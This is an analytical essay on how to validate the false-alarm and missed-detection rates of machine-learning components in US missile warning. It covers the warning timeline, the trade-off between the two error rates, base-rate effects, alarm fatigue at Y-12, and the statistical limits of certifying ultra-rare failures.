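# Validating the false alarm and missed-detection rates of AI-enabled missile warning

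## How missile warning works and what its error rates measure

Missile warning means detecting missile launches, judging whether the missiles threaten a defended country, and reporting the result to people who can act on it. The United States uses infrared sensors on satellites to detect the heat of rocket motors and radars on the ground to track the missiles. Strategic warning covers nuclear attack on the homeland, while theater warning covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces and populations in a region. Computers have sorted the sensor data since the Cold War, and in the past few years contractors have begun to add machine learning, software that learns from past examples how to tell a missile from everything else.

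The two most important errors in missile warning are false alarms and missed detections. A false alarm is a report of a threatening launch when there is none. A missed detection is a threatening launch that the system fails to report in time. In the nuclear case, a false alarm could lead a president to retaliate against an attack that never happened, and a missed detection could leave the president unable to respond. Both error rates depend on where in the chain of sensors, computers and people the errors are counted.

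### From launch to the president

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, gives a public, minute-by-minute account of the chain. It follows a missile through the American system of the time. Some of the hardware is now gone, but ballistic missiles take as long to arrive as they did in 1985, so the figures still give a fair idea of the time available.

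Within about 30 seconds of launch, infrared satellites flag a possible missile. Over the next minute and a half, the satellites and their ground stations estimate its launch point and direction. A ground computer analyzes the signal, shows the result to an operator who judges whether it is credible, and sends a message to the command posts. Within another half minute, the system labels the event as a threat or not.

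Radars then search for the missile. In Marsh's account, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, in Greenland, England and Alaska, cover intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) coming over the pole, and coastal radars called Pave Paws cover missiles from submarines. Radars are used because they rely on a different physical effect from the satellites. A solar reflection can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives no radar track. Warning officers use the term "dual phenomenology" for the rule that both kinds of sensor must agree. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defense command, reports high confidence in a launch only when two kinds of sensor have confirmed it.

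While the radars search, any of four command posts can open a missile display conference, where duty officers evaluate the sensor report. NORAD staff phone the sensor sites to ask whether their screens show the same thing, check the object against the catalog of things already in orbit, and look for solar activity or intelligence about a planned test. If the sites confirm the launch, the commander calls a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and may start precautions such as readying bombers for take-off. The last level, the missile attack conference, adds the president, and the NORAD commander gives an assessment with high or low confidence. (Marsh at one point reserves this conference for high-confidence assessments, but in her timelines it can go ahead on low confidence when the radars are slow.) Nobody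 had convened a missile attack conference when she wrote.

| Step, in minutes after launch | ICBM, 30-minute flight | Submarine-launched missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 2 | 2 |
| System labels it threat or no threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirms it | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD commander gives an assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last moment for a launch order | 27 | 9 |
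| Minutes left for the president | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

The last two rows assume that crews need three minutes to carry out a launch order. Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic, given the shock and confusion that a real order would cause. A six-minute delay would leave the president 14 to 18 minutes to decide against an ICBM and none against a submarine's missile. If the submarine's missile flies on a low trajectory, the radar detects it later, which shortens the warning further.

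Suppose a satellite crew correctly reports a submarine launch at two minutes and the radar confirms it at nine and a half. This counts as a detection for the satellite crew, but it is close to a miss for a president who wanted high confidence before deciding whether to retaliate.

### What counts as an error

A 2011 instruction from Strategic Command, the US command responsible for nuclear forces, divides missile warning into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a missile launch or other event from known satellites and from background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means using features such as location and direction to determine whether the event threatens US interests. Notification means delivering the result to the command centers. Hayes (2026) quotes the released parts of the instruction, known as SI 534-16, at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction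 534-16*, and cautions that newer procedures may have replaced some of them.

Each role has what Strategic Command calls an anomalous report rate, which is tied to how well the system performs that role. The relationship can be adjusted, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". The roles also fail in different ways. A system can mistake glare for a launch, or detect a real test launch but wrongly predict that the missile will land in Alaska. Both errors produce a false alarm, but an engineer would fix them in different parts of the system.

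Strategic Command also names four reporting errors. It defined them for theater warning crews, from whom it accepts more false reports in exchange for speed, so the definitions apply to nuclear warning only by analogy. A false report is one that a crew releases for an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release. A mission failure is an event that met the criteria but that no operator released. A double release happens when one crew releases reports of a single real missile under two track numbers. Mistyping means putting an event in the wrong class, such as confusing a theater missile with what Strategic Command calls a combined early warning event.

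These errors do not correspond exactly to false alarms and missed detections. A crew that reports a real missile has still made a false report if the missile fell outside the release criteria. A test that measured only whether the system detected the launch would not record double releases or mistyping, yet either could mislead a commander about what is coming. Marsh describes a related problem in strategic warning, where the display may show two launches if a satellite and a radar place the same launch in different spots, and debris can make four or five missiles look like 30.

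The procedures that affect these rates can also change. In peacetime, theater crews must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against operator slips. In a crisis or war, a site commander may reduce the requirement to one action.

False alarm rates differ most because they are measured at different stages of the warning chain. Early on, software links infrared detections into tracks, and most tracks are not missiles. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gives a figure of about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. Far fewer events lead to a conference call. Marsh's data for 1980 show 3,815 routine missile display conferences, 149 conferences to evaluate possible threats, two threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference. The false alarm rate for that year could be 149, two or zero, depending on which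 conferences are counted. Sennott and Crissey, whose model of accidental war Marsh criticizes, treated every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, while Marsh counted only cases that reached a threat assessment conference without a real launch.

The meaning of "false" also changes from one stage of the warning process to the next. A false track usually involves no missile, whereas many conferences concerned real missiles on test flights, which officers examined and correctly dismissed.

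Even figures for the early stages are hard to reconcile. C4ISRNET reported in January 2024 that Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents a month. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where crews operate the satellites. At 1,200 false tracks per launch, one quiet shift would generate more than 7,000 false tracks, so the two outlets almost certainly counted different things.

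### The trade-off between the two errors

At every stage, a person or a program has to settle how much evidence is enough. Suppose the software gives each track a score, *s*, which is higher the more the track looks like a threatening missile. The threshold, *t*, is the score at which the system reports an attack. Two probabilities follow from it:

Detection probability = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given a threatening launch)

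False alarm probability = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given no threatening launch)

The missed-detection rate is one minus the detection probability. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection probability and the false alarm probability. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold, so choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve.

To illustrate the tradeoff between false alarms and missed detections with invented numbers, suppose the scores of harmless tracks follow a bell curve centered on 0 and those of real launches follow one centered on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1.

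| Threshold | Detection probability | False alarm probability per track |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.003% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 eliminates about 94% of false alarms but increases the share of launches missed from 2.3% to 15.9%. A claim of a large cut in false alarms is therefore incomplete without the change in missed detections.

Marsh wrote that neither error can fall without the other rising, which is true along a single curve. (She calls a missed attack a Type I error, the reverse of common usage.) Better sensors or software can move the whole curve. If real launches in the example scored 6 on average instead of 4, a threshold of 3 would catch 99.87% of them with no more false alarms than before. Machine learning would have to deliver that kind of improvement to be worth having, rather than just a new threshold on the old curve.

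The table gives the false alarm probability per track, whereas a false alarm rate is per unit of time. At 10,000 harmless tracks a day, a threshold of 3 would give about 13 false alarms daily. More sensitive sensors generate more tracks, so the false alarm rate can rise even if the software is no less accurate on each track.

Requiring both infrared and radar sensors to detect a launch (dual phenomenology) reduces false alarms but misses more launches, as a stricter threshold would. If infrared and radar errors are independent, as Marsh assumed, the chance of both sensors raising a false alarm together is the product of their individual false alarm probabilities, which are already small. Detection probabilities also multiply, so if each sensor independently catches 98% of launches, both will catch only 96%. Waiting for the radar also takes minutes.

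### Where machine learning enters

Filtering false tracks is the best-documented use of AI in missile warning. Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, has developed a program called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main US constellation of warning satellites. The program compares features of a track, such as speed, shape and altitude, with profiles of known missiles. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET that the program would mark a track as doubtful but still show it to an operator, who would make the decision.

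Reim reports that the algorithms cut false tracks by 80%. Northrop Grumman's page, *Ground Systems*, gives 70%, calls the program a "concept", and says its source material is archived real and false tracks from SBIRS. Starting from 1,200 false tracks per launch, those cuts would leave 240 or 360. Neither figure comes with a missed-detection rate, though Stengel said the aim was for the software to misclassify no real missiles. If operators still look at every doubtful track, the filter alone cannot cause a missed detection, but it saves less work, and missed detections then depend on how closely a busy operator examines a track that the software has already called doubtful. Northrop planned delivery for early 2025, but the filter's entry into service has not been publicly confirmed, so it should be classed as in development.

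The strongest evidence of machine learning in actual use comes from FORGE, the Space Force's new ground software for infrared satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted its data-processing component for operations on September 23, 2025. SciTec (2025), the company that built the component, says that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system much more sensitive. The official accounts from Space Systems Command, which bought the software, and Space Operations Command, whose crews use it, describe gains in accuracy and speed but don't mention AI. The evidence for fielded machine learning is therefore a contractor's press release, which gives no error rates. According to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025), FORGE will not fully replace the legacy SBIRS ground system for nuclear warning until the Space Force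 fields FORGE's command-and-control part.

Classifying launches by type and likely target is an obvious next use, but it is harder to document because SciTec does not itemize what its machine learning does. Stengel conceded that each time a foreign military changes its weapons, the developers have to add the new ones to the training data.

The most recent public example of software that combines many sensors is only a solicitation. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a Defense Innovation Unit request, with bids due on September 24, 2026, for a tool that would merge radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports within five seconds and issue alerts with confidence scores. The Pentagon wants the tool to support both human analysts and automated workflows. Such a tool could weaken dual phenomenology if it entered the warning chain. The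 rule relies on two separate lines of evidence, and a single program that interprets both could make the same mistake about each.

The sensors are also changing. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, October 1, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, from a series dating to 1970. SBIRS remains in service, and its last satellite began operating in 2023. Next-Gen OPIR, its successor in high orbit, is late. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* records a slip in the first launch from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026 and a budget request to cancel the polar satellites. Outrocket's launch tracker, *USSF-57*, now lists that first launch for 2027. Another constellation, in medium orbit, is still partly at the design stage, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF's Resilient Missile Warning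 Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone*. Combat Forces Command also accepted a new long-range radar in Alaska in December 2025. A filter trained on the SBIRS archive will have no such archive for the new satellites when they start operating.

People disagree about what would justify trusting AI with nuclear warning. Some argue that no feasible amount of testing can certify error rates as low as nuclear warning requires. Others believe missile warning could adopt standards of evidence from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also have to guard against very rare failures. Others, more permissively, say AI need only do better than the current systems and analysts. Some critics hold that no error rate, however low, could justify launching nuclear weapons on a warning alone.

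## Why an accurate detector still produces mostly false alarms

Each of these views assumes some level of trust in an alarm, which the two error rates alone cannot determine. The detection probability is the chance of an alarm given an attack. A duty officer looking at an alarm needs to know its predictive value, which is the chance of an attack given the alarm. When attacks are rare, the detection probability can be 99% while the predictive value is close to zero.

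*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), the classic statement of the problem, is about software that detects hackers, but it begins with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1%, or 9,999, also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In missile warning, the base rate is how often real attacks occur.

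### Bayes' theorem applied to warning

To find the predictive value, divide the real alarms you expect by all the alarms you expect, real and false. Bayes' theorem puts this in symbols. Let *b* be the probability of an attack before anyone sees the sensor data, *d* the detection probability and *f* the probability of a false alarm when there is no attack:

P(attack, given an alarm) = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

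Suppose a system decides every ten minutes whether an attack is under way, which makes 52,560 decisions a year. It detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in every million decisions made when there is no attack. If attacks come once a century on average, the system produces 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 true alarms a year and about 0.053 false ones, or one false alarm every 19 years. Only about 16% of alarms are real, so about five in six are false even though the system almost never errs.

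| Assumed attack rate | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.00099 | 0.053 | 2% |
| Once in 100 years | 0.0099 | 0.053 | 16% |
| Once in 10 years | 0.099 | 0.053 | 65% |
| Once a year | 0.99 | 0.053 | 95% |

An alarm that is real 16% of the time is still very informative. It raises the chance of an attack in that ten-minute window from about one in five million to about one in six. Whether one in six is enough to act on depends on how harmful a false alarm and a missed attack would each be, which also determines where to set the threshold.

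*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automating nuclear systems, notes that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed detections. Nearly all the gain in predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, would come from reducing false alarms. If a real attack happens once a century, raising detection from 99% to 100% leaves the predictive value at 16%, while cutting false alarms tenfold raises it to 65%. Reaching 95% would take a system that gives a false alarm once in about 100 million decisions made when there is no attack, or once every 1,900 years.

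### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A developer who advertises "99.99% accurate" software has told a buyer very little, because the number of false alarms also depends on how often the software makes a decision. If the phrase means one false alarm per 10,000 decisions made when there is no attack, a system that decides once a day gives a false alarm about every 27 years. One that decides every ten minutes gives about five a year, and one that decides every second gives more than 3,000 a year. If attacks came once a century and the system decided every ten minutes, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

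A program that never reported an attack would be more than 99.99% accurate, because a real attack would come only about once in five million decisions. An accuracy claim therefore needs to include the number of decisions it is based on and give the false alarm and missed-detection rates separately.

Because attacks are rare, a silent system is almost always right, even if it would miss many attacks. In the once-a-century case, the chance that an attack is under way while the system is silent is about one in 500 million. If the system missed half of all attacks, that chance would still be only about one in ten million. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. Years of correct silence therefore provide almost no evidence about the missed-detection rate.

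### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

The last row of the table, one attack a year, is a rate rather than a forecast, and it may apply only for the few weeks of a crisis. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) records that US forces spent 30 days on heightened alert during the Cuban missile crisis. At one attack a year, the chance of an attack in 30 days is about 8%, which is not an unreasonable figure for October 1962. An alarm in such a month would have about a 95% chance of being real, compared with 16% in calmer years, even though the software and its error rates are the same.

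In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the odds of attack after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the sensor data are if there is an attack than if there is none. Here it is 0.99 divided by one in a million, or 990,000, in both calm and crisis, so the results differ only because the odds before the alarm differ. In calm, odds of 1 to 5.3 million become roughly 1 to 5. In the crisis, odds of 1 to 53,000 become roughly 19 to 1.

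A second sensor's result updates the probability in the same way. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019), a paper on radar, uses the probability after one measurement as the starting point for the next. If a radar catches 98% of attacks and confirms one in 1,000 false alarms, with errors unrelated to the satellite's, its confirmation raises the probability of a real attack from 16% to 99.5%. If the radar finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.4%. Dual phenomenology, which checks a warning with two different kinds of sensor, relies on this calculation. If a single program made the same mistake about both sensors, the true probability would stay near 16%.

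NORAD has in effect used a rough version of this reasoning. According to Barrett and colleagues, who draw on the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, it gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and had high confidence in an attack if any two gave positive indications. Strategic intelligence worked somewhat like an estimate of the probability of attack made before the sensor data arrived. In a crisis, when intelligence already pointed to war, a positive indication from a single sensor could be enough for high confidence. NORAD could also treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

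Such rules make sense if attack really is more likely, but they also let more false alarms through. Suppose the crisis makes attacks 100 times as frequent and the looser rules make false alarms 100 times as frequent too. The predictive value is then back at 16%, while officers who remember the table's last row believe it is 95%. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that developers have very little data from nuclear crises to train on, so the software's own error rate may also change.

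Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, thinks it is only partly true that peacetime is safe because nobody would believe a warning out of the blue. Relations between two countries can sour quickly, and an accident can be severe enough to change how leaders see the situation. Whether people believe a warning also depends on what they expect an attack to look like. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning in 1983, doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles.

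### The unknown base rate

No country has been attacked with nuclear missiles, so the base rate in the table is an assumption, and the historical record is consistent with a wide range of rates. The United States has run missile warning radars for about 65 years. If attacks came at a steady rate of once a century, the chance of seeing none in 65 years would be 52%. At once in 1,000 years, it would be 94%. Yet an alarm would be real 16% of the time at the first rate and 2% at the second. The record is evidence against much higher rates, since at one attack every 20 years the chance of 65 years without an attack would be about 4%.

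The base rate may also have varied over time. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes this point about smaller Cold War conflicts that might have drawn the great powers into war with each other. None did, but this may reflect successful de-escalation rather than low risk. A base rate estimated from those years would apply to later years only if leaders stayed as good at de-escalating, or as lucky.

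Attempts to apply Bayes' theorem to nuclear war have the same problem. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the US warning and command system, concedes that with so little evidence the figures "may be fuzzy". *What Are the Odds* (2018) combines assumed probabilities for three routes to nuclear war into an overall risk that it calls quite high. Lower assumed probabilities would give a lower risk, and the paper also says that assured knowledge is not possible.

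The predictive value of a nuclear alarm is therefore never known exactly, however well engineers measure the detector. They can give a range of predictive values for a range of base rates, as the table does. They could also report only the likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the base rate, and let the commander judge how likely an attack was before the alarm. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) proposes a similar approach for intelligence analysts, who would revise their belief in a coming crisis as each signal arrived. Either way, someone has to supply a starting probability, and two competent officers could supply very different ones.

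### How false alarms cause missed detections

Axelsson doubted that people who receive alarms would judge each one afresh, as the arithmetic so far has assumed. In his example, a small computer network produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be about one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but he cited studies of plant operators which suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

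High traffic volume can also produce more false alarms than analysts can review. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) calculates that, at typical false alarm rates, a network that inspects every packet would need more than 37,000 analysts on each shift.

A break-in at a nuclear weapons site shows how guards can dismiss real alarms. On July 28, 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences around a store of highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that alarms went off immediately, but one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another had the protesters on a camera screen and didn't notice them. Guards heard hammering on the wall and assumed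 it was maintenance work. The first officer to drive up noticed the protesters only when they came over to surrender.

The sensors had worked. Dillon, Burns and John (2018), in *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis*, say that guards ignored the alarm because Y-12 had hundreds of false ones every month. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) adds that wildlife set off the motion detectors so often that guards assumed every alarm was false. (An interview in The Daily Beast mentions more than 1,000 false alarms a day, so the counts are shaky.)

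The Inspector General wrote more cautiously that false alarms and overuse of stopgaps for broken equipment "may have led to complacency". False alarms were one of several causes. A camera covering the point of entry had been out of service for about six months, and guards said that maintenance crews often turned up unannounced.

An upgrade caused part of the problem. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that the site had connected a new, more sensitive alarm system to its old sensors, which increased false and nuisance alarms by nearly 25%. The audit does not support the Belfer Center's description of this increase as "exponential". From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35% of the alarms operators handled, and operators said the constant distraction made them less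 efficient.

A more sensitive detector can thus make a site less likely to catch an intruder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sensors detect 99% of intruders but guards follow up only half the alarms. The site then catches about 50% of intruders. If the sensors detect 90% and guards follow up 95% of alarms, the site catches about 86%. People may also turn the alarm off. Dillon and colleagues note that the gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had been inhibited for a year so that false alarms would not wake the crew.

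In missile warning, the comparison with Y-12 holds best for operators at the bottom of the chain. An operator who sees 1,200 false tracks for every real launch is in much the same position as the Y-12 guards, and a good filter could reduce the number of launches the operator overlooks. An alarm that reaches senior officers once in 19 years is too rare to make them stop paying attention.

A better reputation can also make people higher in the chain of command too willing to trust a false alarm. Podvig argues that Russian officers were less likely to trust any alarm from their warning system because they knew it had decayed. American officers regard theirs as highly reliable and might not question a credible false alarm. The American system could therefore produce fewer false alarms and still carry a higher risk of a mistaken launch. If an upgrade halved the number of false alarms but made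 leaders three times as likely to act on each one, mistaken launches would be 50% more frequent.

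## The view that testing cannot certify such low error rates

Bayes' theorem needs error rates as inputs. The most pessimistic of the four views holds that nobody can measure these rates for nuclear warning, because the errors must be so rare that no test of practical length would reveal them. The argument comes from two 1993 papers on life-critical software, meaning software whose failure can kill people. Butler and Finelli, who worked for NASA, were thinking mainly of flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, though they also mentioned the arming of nuclear warheads. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by a different statistical method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

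Neither pair claimed that such software must be unreliable. Engineers might build a system that meets its target, but they would not know this until it had been in use for a very long time.

### The argument from life-critical software

Butler and Finelli treated a program as a black box, which testers check by feeding it inputs and examining the outputs. In their example, the program must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program at that limit would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

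Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take 340,000 years to find. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. At the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Testers find the frequent bugs first, so the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

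A target of one false alarm in 1,000 years is more than a thousand times looser than Butler and Finelli's example, but it is still far too strict to test directly.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose false alarms occur independently at a steady rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

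e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

Showing a rate below one in 1,000 years therefore takes about 3,000 years without a false alarm. The same reasoning applies to missed detections. If the system misses each launch with probability *p*, the chance of detecting all *n* independent launches is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Error-free record needed |
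|---|---|
| Less than one false alarm a year | 3 years |
| Less than one in 19 years | 57 years |
| Less than one in 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| Less than one in 1,900 years | 5,700 years |
| At least 99% of launches detected | 299 launches |
| At least 99.9% detected | 2,995 launches |
| At least 99.99% detected | 29,956 launches |

If one attack occurs per century, false alarm rates of one in 19 years and one in 1,900 years give the predictive values of 16% and 95% worked out earlier. Even if US missile warning radars had produced no false alarms in their roughly 65 years of operation, that record would only show a rate below one in 22 years. A single false alarm during the test would raise the required test time from 3,000 years to about 4,700.

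Running extra copies of the software would not shorten the wait, because they would all process the same sensor data and give the same answers. Replaying old data is more promising. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers can certify a slow system if they can run it much faster than real time. A warning program that normally makes one decision every ten minutes could work through 3,000 years of decisions in six months if each took a tenth of a second. However, the test would need 3,000 years of varied and realistic sensor data, and most of it would have to be simulated because the main series of US infrared warning satellites began only in 1970.

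The argument is much weaker lower in the warning chain, where false tracks are so common that testers can measure their rate within days. The difficulty arises with the rare alarms that reach senior officers.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has run without failure for a time *t*₀ is likely to keep going. They began with an observer who considers every failure rate equally plausible. After the clean period, the observer's belief about the rate λ has the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the survival chance e^(−λ*t*) over that density gives:

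P(no failure for a further time *t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a failure-free period gives only an even chance of another equally long one. Ten failure-free years would give about a 1% chance of 1,000 more.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that nobody starts out so ignorant, so they also considered an observer with some prior confidence in the system. They supposed that the system runs for 1,000 hours (six weeks) without failure, and that the observer then wants even odds that it will run for a million hours (114 years) without failure. In one example that meets these conditions, before the test the observer must already have given the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the six weeks without failure raised that chance to only 50%.

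### Why misses are harder to measure than false alarms

False alarm rates can be tested every day in peacetime. *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a page from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the satellites record thousands of non-missile events a year, including explosions, fires and plane crashes. Testers can run new software beside the legacy system, give it no authority, and log every alarm it would have raised. They learn that an alarm was false within about half an hour, when nothing lands. This measures only the peacetime rate, and strict targets still take too long to verify, but the trials use real events.

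No missile warning system has faced a nuclear attack, so the record is compatible with any missed-detection rate from 0 to 100%.

Test launches and space launches are the obvious substitute. Before SBIRS was complete, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that US satellites tracked over 300 missile events in a typical year. Detecting 300 independent launches without a miss would be barely enough to support a claim of 99% detection. A Lockheed Martin executive quoted by Futurism put ballistic missile launches worldwide at more than 1,000 a year. Three years at that pace without a miss could support a claim of 99.9%, provided the satellites had a chance to see every launch.

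Those claims would apply only to launches like the ones in the sample. A nuclear attack could involve hundreds of missiles at once, some from submarines in unexpected places, while the enemy tries to blind or deceive the sensors. Wartime launches of conventional missiles come closer to these conditions in some respects. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and knew of no way to convert an estimate of reliability in one environment into an estimate for another.

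*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) quantifies the problem of conditions that are rare in testing but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and then sold in a snowy region. If a condition appears in a fraction ε of tests, testers need about 3/ε tests to be 95% sure of meeting it at least once. So if one recorded launch in 1,000 resembled the start of a nuclear attack, an archive would need about 3,000 launches to have a 95% chance of containing such a case. If the condition never appears in testing but always appears in use, the estimated failure rate can, in the worst case, be off by at least 25 percentage points on average, however many tests are run. Testers can avoid this limit by deliberately staging the condition, if they know what to stage.

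Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. If the software overlooks a test launch, testers find out only if they learn of the launch from another sensor, an intelligence report or a public announcement. A developer judged on visible errors therefore has a reason to raise the detection threshold, which reduces false alarms but adds misses that mostly go unnoticed.

### Why updates and repeated frames weaken the evidence

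The zero-failure bound assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, which could be worse by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterward without a failure. Retraining a machine learning model is even harder to judge than an ordinary fix, because it can change the model's response to almost any input.

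A warning model would need frequent retraining to keep up with new weapons and satellites. If developers retrain it every year, each version will have at most one year of operation without false alarms. That record can't support an upper limit below three false alarms a year, even if every version is perfect. Earlier versions provide some evidence about later ones, but only if someone can show that the update didn't make the model worse.

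Testers can also overstate how many trials they have by counting each frame separately. A satellite may take hundreds of frames of a single launch. If the software misclassifies the first frame because of an unusual plume or a bright cloud, it will probably misclassify the next one too.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyzes a similar case, in which software on a taxiing aircraft uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs. The software checks 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six. Suppose it misses the sign in 10% of images. It would fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000 if the errors were independent, but one in ten if all 12 images succeeded or failed together. Pai assumes independence to set the requirement for each image but says that engineers can't assume it when checking whether the software meets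 that requirement. For missile warning, a launch is thus at most one trial, however many frames it fills. Several missiles in one salvo may not count as separate trials either, since they share the same weather and background.

If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider a safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power plant that was meant to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Under the usual assumptions, 99% confidence that it meets this target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. They suppose that the assessor sees a 5% chance that successes cluster together. Under the most cautious interpretation of that doubt, confidence rises as successful tests accumulate,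 reaches a peak and then falls toward zero. After enough perfect results, the assessor must seriously consider that the tests may be too easy, or that whoever checks the answers may be overlooking failures. Both are plausible in an archive made up mostly of routine test launches.

### Ways to reduce the burden

Defenders of measurement reply that testing is never the only evidence, because engineers also know how developers built and checked the software and how similar systems have performed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, a cautious way to use that knowledge. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 90% sure that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Many probability distributions for the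 failure rate can fit those beliefs, and the calculation uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

This caution usually means more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many tests would justify 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who begins by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free tests. A conservative assessor who commits to only part of that belief needs about 47,000. If one test fails, the totals rise to about 9,200 and 52,000.

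Prior evidence shortens testing only when it is very strong. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software can never give a false alarm. For the other 10%, the assessor assumes the unacceptable rate that is hardest to rule out, just over one false alarm in 1,000 years. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is acceptable then takes about 750 years without a false alarm, instead of 3,000. If the assessor starts out 94% sure, it takes about 190 years.

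Such a starting point is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding again, if nothing else is known about it. Eight successes would give a 90% chance, but someone would first have to show that all eight earlier systems were ultra-reliable. The belief that software can never fail is also more plausible for a short, fully checked program than for a machine learning classifier, whose developers expect it to make some mistakes. Salako and Muhammad accept that demonstrating ultra-high reliability is often infeasible.

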